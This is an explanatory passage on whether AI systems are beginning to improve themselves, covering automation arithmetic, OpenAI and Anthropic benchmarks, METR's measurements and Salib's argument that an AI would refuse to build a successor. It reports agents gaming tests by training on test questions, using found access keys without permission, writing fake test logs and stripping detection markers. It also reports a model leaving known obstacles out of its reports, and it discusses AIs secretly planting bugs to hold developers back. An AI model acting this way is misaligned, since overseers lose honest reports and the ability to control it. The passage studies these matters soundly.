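Simple arithmetic supports the idea of a line. If people must do a share h of the work and agents do the rest instantly, research can go at most 1/h times as fast as before. The limit is 2 if people do half the work, 10 if they do a tenth, and 100 if they do a hundredth. If people do nothing, they no longer set any limit, so automating the last hundredth of the work matters more than automating the first nine-tenths.

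But the same formula rises smoothly at every share above zero. Long before the human share reaches zero, another limit, such as a shortage of chips, would probably take over. This favours a gradual handover, which is also how several developers describe their plans. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that humans at his company xAI were "gradually getting less and less in the loop", though the process was not yet fully automated. OpenAI has announced an automated research intern that does well-defined tasks under human direction. The company wants to follow it by March 2028 with an automated researcher that can choose its own questions with less supervision.

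A gradual handover could still bring rapid change. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson expected an AI revolution to resemble the agricultural or industrial revolutions, with many people improving many technologies, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Yet Yudkowsky's 2013 paper cites an earlier prediction by Hanson that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

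The evidence so far fits the gradual view better, because developers have handed tasks over to AI systems one kind at a time. A sharp threshold could still matter for control. A person who only approves each training run does not make it faster, but can still stop it by refusing approval. Humans "leaving the loop" may mean that they no longer do the work or that they can no longer stop it. The second could happen on a particular day even if the first takes ten years.

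### What people now call recursive self-improvement

Disputes about whether recursive self-improvement has begun are often disputes about what the term means. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that this has not happened and is not inevitable. Scientific American's report on the same post described systems that build successors "with little human input". By the arithmetic above, needing even a little human input could impose a limit that full autonomy would remove.

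OpenAI uses the term more loosely, to mean that AI helps develop better AI while humans set priorities and judge the results, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The company distinguishes this from "full" recursive self-improvement, which it says it does not yet know how to reach safely. Musk says that each Grok model is "built by the one before it" and, in the same remarks, that people are still involved.

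Researchers outside the companies also disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, requires a system to get better at improving itself, so one round of improvement is not enough. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* covers cases ranging from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, even if the gains soon run out. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press, in a story published by the Los Angeles Times, that a kind of recursive self-improvement has gone on for years, since people use one generation of models to write code for the next.

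Devin met the broadest of these definitions of recursive self-improvement on the day Cognition announced it, when it set up the fine-tuning of a language model. No system had met Anthropic's stricter definition by the summer of 2026. Because both claims can be true, readers learn very little from a headline that the process has "started" unless it also includes how much of the work people still do. A developer can also make the same product sound historic or routine by choosing a definition. The strict definition is more useful for judging whether a system could build its successor alone, and the broad one is better for describing how AI systems' help with AI development grows.

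### Why the process might stay slow

People who expect slower progress can start from Yudkowsky's own description of a young seed AI, which works on small parts with clear measures of success. Coding agents are good at this kind of work because software tests give quick answers and a developer can generate thousands of such problems for training. But it can take months and a large training run to find out whether a research idea was worth pursuing, and even then the result may be due to luck or some other change. A model therefore gets few clear examples from which to learn good judgement about research ideas.

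Thickstun notes that attempts to have models train and improve new systems have brought small gains but no big creative leaps. OpenAI's plan fits with this, because its intern works on tasks that people have defined, and only the future researcher is supposed to set its own questions. This may change, since AI companies hold detailed records of how their staff do research, which Davidson thinks could supply the training data. Agents can also make up for poor judgement by trying more ideas, if they have enough chips.

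Chips may well be the hardest limit. If a company had enough chips for 100 serious experiments a month, a million automated researchers could still run only 100, though they might choose, design and analyse them far better. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, told Transformer that automating research effort would not by itself drive enormous progress. Davidson, who takes the fast view much more seriously, called scarce computing power the strongest objection to it. But he worries that AI systems would find ways to get more from the same chips, for example through better training methods.

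Shortly after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Erdil also said that AI was "very far" from doing even fairly simple software engineering on its own. Devin's work at Cognition in 2026 is hard to reconcile with that claim. But his argument about chips doesn't depend on it, because more capable agents would only use up the available chips sooner.

Training time also limits the pace of improvement. If each generation of model takes three months to train, there can be only four generations in a year, however clever the designers are. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, growth in such a loop can be fast, but its rate cannot become infinite.

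Yudkowsky's "fizzle" rests on a more general worry about diminishing returns, though he leans the other way. In many computer science problems, each equal step of progress takes several times as much computation as the step before. If an investment of w units of thought returns only the logarithm of w, then 1,000 units return about 6.91. Reinvesting that gain raises the next return only to about 6.915, so further rounds add almost nothing. Yudkowsky replied that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from earlier apes to *Homo erectus*. He admitted that this was a great oversimplification, and evolution is a poor guide to language models. Neither the comparison with computer science problems nor the one with evolution can settle the question.

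*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the broadest case for slow change. They use "normal" to describe technologies like electricity, which changed nearly everything but took decades because people had to reorganise their work around it. An invention has to become a product, and organisations then have to learn to use it. Organisations in medicine and other fields where mistakes kill people have good reason to go slowly. Transformer reports that Narayanan also argues that AI systems will run short of information about the real world, and a model that reasons perfectly can still fail if its assumptions are false.

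This argument is convincing for hospitals and factories, but less so for AI companies. A company that builds an agent can give it to its own researchers immediately, without having to persuade a regulator or customer. Davidson similarly argues that AI companies themselves produce much of the data that AI research needs. So AI could improve quickly inside a few companies while the rest of the world adapts at its usual pace, which is close to what proponents of the first view fear. The outside world would still have some influence over the companies, because they need its money, chips and electricity.

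### Salib's argument that an AI would refuse

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, has a different reason to doubt a runaway process. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that an AI capable of building a more powerful successor would have the same reason to fear it that people have. He means "fear" as a metaphor, since the AI need only act as if it were pursuing goals and need not feel anything.

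His example is an AI whose goal is to make paper clips. It builds a stronger AI to collect steel, and the stronger AI takes apart the first one's hardware for the metal. Copying the goal into the successor might not help, because if each AI gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, the first has built a stronger competitor.

Even if the two shared a single reward, their goals could still differ, because a model can learn a goal that only coincided with the reward during training. Salib cites an AI that researchers trained to open chests with keys. Keys had been scarce in training, so when the researchers supplied more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Similarly, an AI rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal. Its successor might find casting more efficient, and would then make more clips without doing any of the bending the first AI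 valued.

Salib argues that whether an AI goes ahead with improving AI depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving AI, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning a successor, which means making it share the first AI's goals. He expects recognition to come first, since ordinary filmgoers understand the danger and GPT-4 could already explain it. Improving AI is harder, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off around human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say", while people and machines both work on alignment.

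Salib's argument, which turns the case for danger against itself, applies only to an AI whose goals stay the same from one task to the next. A coding agent may have no such goals. If its behaviour depends mostly on the instructions it is given, a request to improve a training program is just another task and threatens no lasting aim. Salib accepts that people might use narrow, tool-like systems to improve AI, and his argument does not cover them.

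Salib's argument also requires the AI to act on what it foresees. A model can explain a danger in an essay without acting on it, as people often do. The decision Salib describes may also never fall to a single agent, because a developer can divide the work on a new model into thousands of small repairs and experiments, none of which looks like building a rival.

Even an AI that understood the whole plan might have no real choice. Its developer could retrain it or use another model, and Salib concedes that people may push ahead without the AI's help. This also weakens its motive to refuse. If the AI's goals have a 1% chance of surviving in a successor that people build without it, and a 10% chance if it takes part, it should help and try to shape the result. Salib suggests instead that AI systems might cooperate to hold people back by secretly corrupting data or planting bugs. That would slow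 the research, but it would also mean the developer had already lost control of its agents.

Finally, the argument does not apply to an AI that solves alignment for itself. Such an AI could build stronger successors that keep its goals, including any that are bad for people. Salib replies that if alignment is easier than improving AI, people should be able to solve it soon too. That is reassuring only if people solve it before an AI does, and then use what they have learned.

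Claude offers a small test of Salib's prediction. According to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development, meaning that it can complete most of a given task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Claude's exposure to the arguments about dangerous successors has evidently not stopped it from being useful. The prediction has not really failed, because it concerns systems that could do the whole job, and Claude can't. But for now, Claude's example gives little reason to expect that an AI will slow this work down.

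### Measuring the disagreement

Much of the dispute is about quantities that AI companies could measure. If a company gave its researchers four times as many agents but no more chips, Erdil would expect little extra progress, while Davidson worries that the agents would find ways around the shortage. The company could also split its chips between experiments that agents choose and experiments that its best researchers choose, then compare the resulting models. If the researchers' choices kept producing better models as agents improved, judgement would look like a lasting obstacle.

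Yudkowsky's question about returns is harder to test. A company could give successive models the same starting code, chips and time, and record how much each one improves a small training system. If the gains grew from one model to the next, that would support the fast view, and if they shrank, that would support the slow one, though results on a small system might not carry over to a frontier model. It would also help to know whether the time between generations is falling, and whether progress jumps when people stop approving an agent's decisions or has already sped up by then.

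Researchers could test Salib's argument by training a model to favour a harmless goal, then asking it to train two successors, one with the same goal and one with a conflicting goal. If the tasks were equally difficult and the model did worse work on the second, that would be a sign of the reluctance he predicts. Equally good work on both would be harder to interpret, because the model might not care about the goal, might not have noticed the conflict, or might have noticed it was being tested.

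## How much of a successor agents can build alone

An agent building its successor alone would have to choose research directions, gather data, design the architecture (the arrangement of calculations that turns input into output), run the main training and the further training that follows, test the result, and obtain the chips and money. A mistake in one job, such as using bad data or misreading a test, can spoil the whole training run.

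Agents already do parts of several of these jobs. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell the agents, so it matters what each company measured.

### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets rules for when a model needs stronger safeguards. It covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and a Critical model also requires them during development.

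Under the April 2025 framework, a model reaches High for self-improvement if its effect is roughly that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches Critical if it is either a superhuman research scientist that can fully automate AI research, or able to produce a generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

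High therefore measures how much a model helps researchers. A company could give every researcher an excellent assistant and still need every researcher. Even Critical does not always imply that a model can work without people, because it can reach that level through speed alone. If people still did a tenth of the work, research could in principle go ten times as fast as before, which is twice the speed-up Critical requires.

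OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates Astra High for self-improvement, the first model at that level that the company has released externally. Sol did not reach that level, and neither did any of the three models in the previous summer's GPT-5.6 family, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

### The tests behind the rating

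Mowshowitz reviewed the new system card on his blog, thezvi, and listed the five tests OpenAI used. In the first, the model has to work out why an OpenAI experiment failed from the experiment's code and logs. In another, it writes a kernel, a small program for one calculation, which must run faster on an OpenAI chip than a reference version and give the same output. A third, NanoGPT, measures how much the model can cut the time needed to train a small language model from scratch to a set accuracy. In PostTrainBench Lite, the model trains an existing language model further to improve it at one task, within a fixed budget of time and computing power. In MLE-Bench Revised, it trains a model on data from a machine-learning competition, and OpenAI ranks the predictions against reference solutions.

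Astra reportedly cut NanoGPT training time by 42.87%, making training about 1.75 times as fast, while Sol cut it by 14.59%, making it about 1.17 times as fast. Mowshowitz called the result a huge jump and took it as a sign that models quickly become very helpful at a task once they are good enough at it.

The two models are much closer on ordinary programming. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Sol scores within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition's coding test. Their coding scores would therefore have given little sign that only one had crossed the threshold.

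All five tests give the model a definite goal, so it never has to decide what is worth investigating. None involves a training run of frontier size. Progress is also hard to follow because OpenAI used a partly different set of tests for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, including PaperBench, in which a model tries to reproduce published research.

Mowshowitz doubts that the tests alone give a great picture, but thinks they are good enough when combined with the staff's experience of using the model, which outsiders cannot check. The scores might also be too low. Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and Mowshowitz suspects this made it underperform on some of the biological tests. He offers no evidence that this happened in the self-improvement tests, but a developer relying on such tests has to consider the possibility.

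### Training code

Anthropic has used a test similar to NanoGPT for longer. Claude receives working code that trains a small language model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in the spring of 2026. Anthropic estimated that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

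This is strong evidence that agents have become much better at making training code efficient, but it does not mean that Claude could make Anthropic's next model train 52 times as fast. The speed-up depends on how wasteful the original code is, and expert engineers have already spent years removing waste from the code for frontier models. Those models also train on thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, a problem that does not arise when a small model trains on one machine.

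Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent that proposes many versions of a program, tests them and builds on the best. The agent made one important kernel in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Saving 1% of such a run is worth a lot of money, and today's agents could probably find more savings. But the agent improved only one calculation in the run, and Gemini's engineers still had to plan the run itself.

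Faster code can also lead to a better model, because the developer can use the time saved for more training or more experiments. A new architecture could bring larger gains, but it is harder to test, because a change that helps a small model sometimes does nothing for a large one, and finding out can require a large training run. NanoGPT results are therefore only weak evidence about whether agents can design a frontier model.

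### Data and further training

Agents can also produce training data and train models on it. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), the source of OpenAI's "Lite" version, tested this. Each agent got a powerful chip, ten hours and a small model that had completed only its first stage of training. The agent had to find or generate its own data and choose a training method. The best agent's models averaged 23.2% across the tests, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the small models' developers had released after further training.

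The agents sometimes beat the developers on narrower goals. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max trained one of Google's small Gemma models to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's version. The comparison favors the agent, which only had to raise one score, while Google wanted a model that was good at many things. Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or generating data without permission using access keys they had found.

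Those agents are from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones would probably do better. But the experiment showed that an agent can run the whole process on a small scale, from data to trained model. It also showed how this can go wrong when an agent is trying to raise its score and nobody checks its methods.

Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, without further training. Astra changed only 0.016% of the weights, roughly 130,000 numbers, and the model's score on 500 competition mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. At first, this looked like a much quicker way to improve a model.

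Most of that gain came from reducing a known fault, in which Qwen repeats itself until it runs out of space. This happened on 93% of the problems before the edit and 33.1% afterwards. The fault appears when users switch on the model's long-form "thinking" mode, which is off by default. With the mode off, the original model scored 44–52% in an independent re-run. Astra also tried its method on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself, and raised the score from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

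Finding and repairing a fault among hundreds of millions of numbers is still remarkable, and could be useful to a developer. But the edits to Gemma suggest that editing of this kind adds very little ability to a model without such a fault.

### Staying on course for months

The research and training behind a frontier model take months, and early agents lost track of their task within minutes. METR's time horizons are the best-known record of how agents have changed since then. The figures here are the task lengths at which an agent has a 50% chance of success, and they come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and its later updates.

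| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's older set of tasks, which is not comparable with figures from the newer set. In March 2026, METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The table's values for Claude Opus 4.5 and the models above it predate this correction. These differences do not change the overall trend. The horizon grew about two-hundredfold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in just under three years.

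After that the measurements stop being useful. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January set took people more than eight hours. Once a model completes most of those, its success rate stays above 50% at every task length in the set, so the estimate depends on a few long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve METR fits to the results. METR first estimated 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the true figure for Mythos Preview could be 20 hours or 100.

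METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a doubling time of about four months. If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and kept doubling every four months, it would reach 160 hours, or one working month, around spring 2027. This extrapolation is reasonable, but METR can barely measure the 16-hour figure it starts from.

An agent with a month-long time horizon could still be unable to do a month of a researcher's job. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and their length is measured by how long they take skilled people who are new to the problem. Someone who has worked on the same code for years can be several times as fast. The horizon is also set at a 50% chance of success, which is a poor basis for a very expensive training run.

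### Working for a supervisor

OpenAI says the automated research intern it announced on 6 September 2026 can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Even so, the intern needs a lot of help. Help Net Security reports that people had to step in on over half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Agents therefore completed fewer than half of those tasks alone, and the share is even lower counting failed tasks as well.

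An agent that needs occasional correction can still save a company a great deal of time, for example if a researcher spends five minutes correcting it and it then works for six hours. An agent trying to build a successor alone would get no such correction, and its mistakes would add up over a very long series of tasks.

Anthropic's automation index, which rates pieces of the company's AI research and development by how much of the work Claude can do, suggests a larger role for agents. The share that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and they may overrate work that resembles their own. A constant error could distort the level of the index but would not explain such a steep rise. The more serious uncertainty is whether the tasks Claude leads are the ones that determine how good the next model will be.

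These accounts help clarify OpenAI's High rating for Astra. An agent that completes tasks lasting several days but needs regular correction is a strong assistant, still far from the full automation that would make a model Critical.

### Choosing a question and judging the answer

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on open-ended research, which well-defined tasks leave out. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The work was unpublished, so the answers could not have been in the model's training data. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

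Two projects are a very small sample, and authors may prefer their own approach to a question. NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of the papers it receives. A capable human team with the same odds would have a 56% chance of both its papers being rejected. So the rejections alone are weak evidence of whether agents are worse than people at research.

The contrast within each project is better evidence, because the same agents that handled all the engineering could not produce research the authors accepted. People who expect slow progress would predict roughly this result. The tests used models from the summer of 2026, and repeating them with GPT-6.2 Astra would be useful.

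An agent working alone must also report its results honestly, at least to itself and to the other agents that rely on them. In tests that OpenAI calls Blocker Deception, GPT-6.2 Astra left known obstacles out of its account of its work in 22.28% of cases, up from 11.09% for GPT-6 Astra, according to 24-ore's *Testet e pavarura*. OpenAI says it is concerned and is investigating the cause.

Suppose an agent tests a new training method, finds that one of the comparison runs crashed, and reports a gain without mentioning the crash. A researcher who reads only the report might put the method into a frontier run. OpenAI, in an analysis that Mowshowitz quotes, lists misleading accounts of experiments, altered test results and unsuitable training data among the dangers. It notes that such contributions may look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm.

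Bad reports make Astra less able to build a successor, because research built on them tends to fail. They also make it less safe to let Astra try. A developer can reduce the problem by having other agents repeat important experiments from scratch, but copies of the same model may overlook the same things.

### Chips and money

Nobody has shown an agent obtaining the chips and money for a frontier model. OpenAI's five tests, Anthropic's index of research work and the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues do not cover this. Agents can help draft contracts or plan a data centre, but suppliers and investors make agreements with companies.

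An agent inside an AI company may not need money to build a successor, because the company already has the chips and may let the agent use them. If agents could do all the research and the company gave them a standing allocation of chips, they could build a successor on their own, and the company would control them mainly through its power to withdraw the chips. An agent outside the company would have to earn, steal or borrow enough computing power for a frontier training run, which is far harder than finding enough to run one more copy of itself.

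### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

Agents have already completed many rounds of a narrower form of self-improvement without human help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, a program in which coding agents rewrite their own scaffolds. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software, so the Darwin version tests changes instead, in a process similar to evolution.

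The researchers began with one simple agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had a command line and a file editor. In each round, the program picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. It reviews records of problems the agent failed to solve and proposes one improvement. The agent then makes the change to its own code. The program tests the new version on coding problems and archives it if the new version can still edit code.

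After 80 rounds, the best agent had raised its score on SWE-bench from 20% to 50%. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for reading and editing parts of a file, and had begun generating several solutions and choosing among them. The improved scaffolds also raised the scores of other models.

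The researchers compared this with a version in which the original agent made all the changes, and that version ended with a lower score. Better coding agents were therefore also better at improving coding agents, a real but small case of compounding self-improvement. Some agents also wrote fake logs of tests they hadn't run. When the researchers rewarded agents for doing this less often, one agent removed the markers used to detect it.

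The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could not change the procedure for proposing improvements, which people had written. The agents in *Hyperagents* (2026), by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, can rewrite that procedure as well as the part of themselves that does the task. The researchers also tried them on reviewing papers, grading mathematical proofs and designing rewards for robots. Some of what the agents learned about finding improvements carried over from one kind of task to another.

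In both systems the model's weights stayed the same, which limits how far the agents can improve. A scaffold can call the model many times and use a good test to pick out a correct answer, but only if the model has some chance of finding one. Better tools, notes and checks can raise the chance on each attempt, but the model still has to use them well.

Nobody knows exactly where that ceiling is for a given model. The rise from 20% to 50% shows that the first scaffold scored far below it, so a developer should not assume that an agent's present score is the most its weights can achieve. But the easy improvements run out, and each further round adds less until somebody supplies a better model.

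### Which successor agents have built

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* and *Hyperagents* show that agents can build a successor if the successor only needs a better scaffold. The agents repeatedly rewrote their own code, though people supplied the model, the tests and the computers. In this weak sense, Mowshowitz's prediction would now be wrong for a good coding agent. It was probably right for the Devin of March 2024, which resolved fewer than one in seven issues and had no system like these around it.

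Agents can also run a training recipe that changes a model's weights, and sometimes improve it. *PostTrainBench* and the NanoGPT result show this for small models. The best agents of late 2026 can do more of this work than Devin could at its launch, when it only got an existing procedure running.

No published evidence shows an agent building a new frontier model from start to finish. Agents are close to doing much of the engineering, but people still provide the chips, choose the research directions, correct agents' work on longer tasks and decide whether the results justify a large training run. How quickly agents take over the remaining work will depend partly on how much they already speed up the research that improves them.

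## Whether faster AI research feeds on itself

Suppose coding takes up half of an AI researcher's work, and an agent makes the coding ten times as fast. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 55, with 5 days for coding and 50 for everything else, so the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

AI progress may speed up by less than the project does, because progress also depends on how many chips a company has for experiments and training. Acceleration is the present rate of progress in AI capabilities divided by an earlier rate. A company can have enormous uplift with little acceleration, or accelerate without any uplift, for example because its staff discover a better training method. AI research feeds on itself only if AI causes acceleration and the resulting better models cause more of it.

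### What programmers gain from AI

In METR's trial of early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI, which corresponds to an uplift of about 0.84. That result is now out of date. METR repeated the experiment with newer models and concluded, in its *February 2026 progress report*, that these do speed programmers up. But METR no longer trusts the method, because some developers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the study. A trial can't measure the programmers who benefit most from AI if they refuse to work without it, so METR thinks the raw data understate the gain.

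A survey avoids this problem but depends on people judging themselves correctly. When METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools, the median participant reported working three times as fast, but said the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR asked. Participants also estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, around the time the trial found a slowdown. The survey and trial participants did different work, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason to suspect that people overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's staff gave the lowest figures of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

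Code output is easier to count. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. In July, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used this figure to estimate how much AI was helping Anthropic's researchers. Kwa presents the estimate as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

It is hard to tell from the increase in code how much faster research has become. If coding used to be half of the work, and each piece of code still needed as much other work as before, then faster coding could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold rise would then require the other work to have been at most an eighth of the total. So either AI has sped up much of the other work too, or engineers now write a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered with before.

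How much the extra code raises output depends on how well it can stand in for other work. Suppose output is the square root of the product of code and other work, so each counts equally and more of one can partly make up for less of the other. Eight times as much code then raises output by a factor of 2.8. If the extra code is useless, output doesn't rise at all. One reader of Kwa's post described something close to this, in which easier coding let a team test more product ideas but they found good ones about as often as before. The eightfold figure therefore reflects a large change at Anthropic, but it is a poor measure of how much faster the research goes.

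### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR studied acceleration more directly when Anthropic let it examine internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It saw test scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and staff numbers, and employee surveys, and it interviewed about 15 people. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

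The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI designed to combine many tests into a single score. This score can keep rising after models have reached the top of the easier tests. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had become roughly twice as fast, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

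METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, but calls this very uncertain, and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted.

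The 80% is AI's share of the increase in the rate of progress, not its share of the research. The rate rose by 0.9, from 1 to 1.9. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it added 0.72 and other causes added 0.18. Without AI, Anthropic would then be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI multiplies that rate by 1.6. At the ends of METR's interval, the same calculation gives AI a factor of about 1.4 or 2.1.

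Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life". AI was therefore speeding up research well before it could build its successor alone.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. The missing evidence matters most for the 80% figure, because the public version leaves out most of the reasoning behind it. The figure of 1.9 is easier to check, because METR was able to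 publish the chart of scores and other people have tried fitting their own lines to it.

### Different lines through the same scores

METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the scores. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do.

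Epoch's public index also looks steadier. Its best score has grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to data from September 2026. This is compatible with an acceleration at Anthropic, because the best public model often comes from another company and companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz admits that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic produced Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change in the rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

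Those models strongly affect the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Anthropic's own estimates of the acceleration rose over the same autumn, from 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku because METR included newer, unreleased models. The rise from 1.5 to 1.9 could mean that progress is still speeding up. But the period since October 2025 is so short that a few strong models at the end of it can also make the line much steeper.

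In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user fits several other trend lines to METR's scores with help from Claude. He finds that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well. He also notes that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and suspects that they are versions of the same underlying models. If he is right, the chart has fewer independent data points than it appears to. His fit still includes a considerable acceleration after the jump, and METR argues that a jump alone cannot explain the scores.

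A jump could come from training a larger kind of model, which a company cannot repeat every few months. *Over eight months of progress in two* raised this problem soon after Mythos Preview appeared and discussed whether the model was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. The later models make a faster trend more likely, though a year of scores isn't enough to be sure.

Even a lasting acceleration in AI progress need not come from AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares straight and curved trend lines by how well they predict scores that Epoch had held back. It finds strong evidence of an acceleration in three of its four measures, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People developed that method, and the faster progress it brought does not show that the new models were speeding up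 the search for the next one.

Another weakness is that the index covers tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models score close to the maximum on many of them. METR's evaluations of public models have had the same problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also states that these abilities are getting harder to measure. A doubling on the index could therefore correspond to a smaller gain on the vaguer problems researchers face, or to a larger one if the tests no longer measure the best models' full ability.

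The combined evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic very likely, probably by a factor of between 1.4 and 2. AI likely caused a good part of it, but this conclusion depends more on trusting METR.

### A threshold short of full automation

In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that covered automated research by its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence about the overall risk. METR also criticised the report's argument for missing the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

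Judging by the following months, the criticism was right. The argument that a model is safe because it cannot replace researchers does not apply to a model that makes them much faster. When research moves twice as fast, laws and safety tests fall behind, whether people or AI systems do the work.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the company's rules for stronger safeguards, now has a threshold for acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the version that took effect in July. The threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the cause, rather than growth in compute or other inputs. By the arithmetic above, AI's own contribution is a factor of only about 1.6, but the rule does not require AI to double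 the rate by itself.

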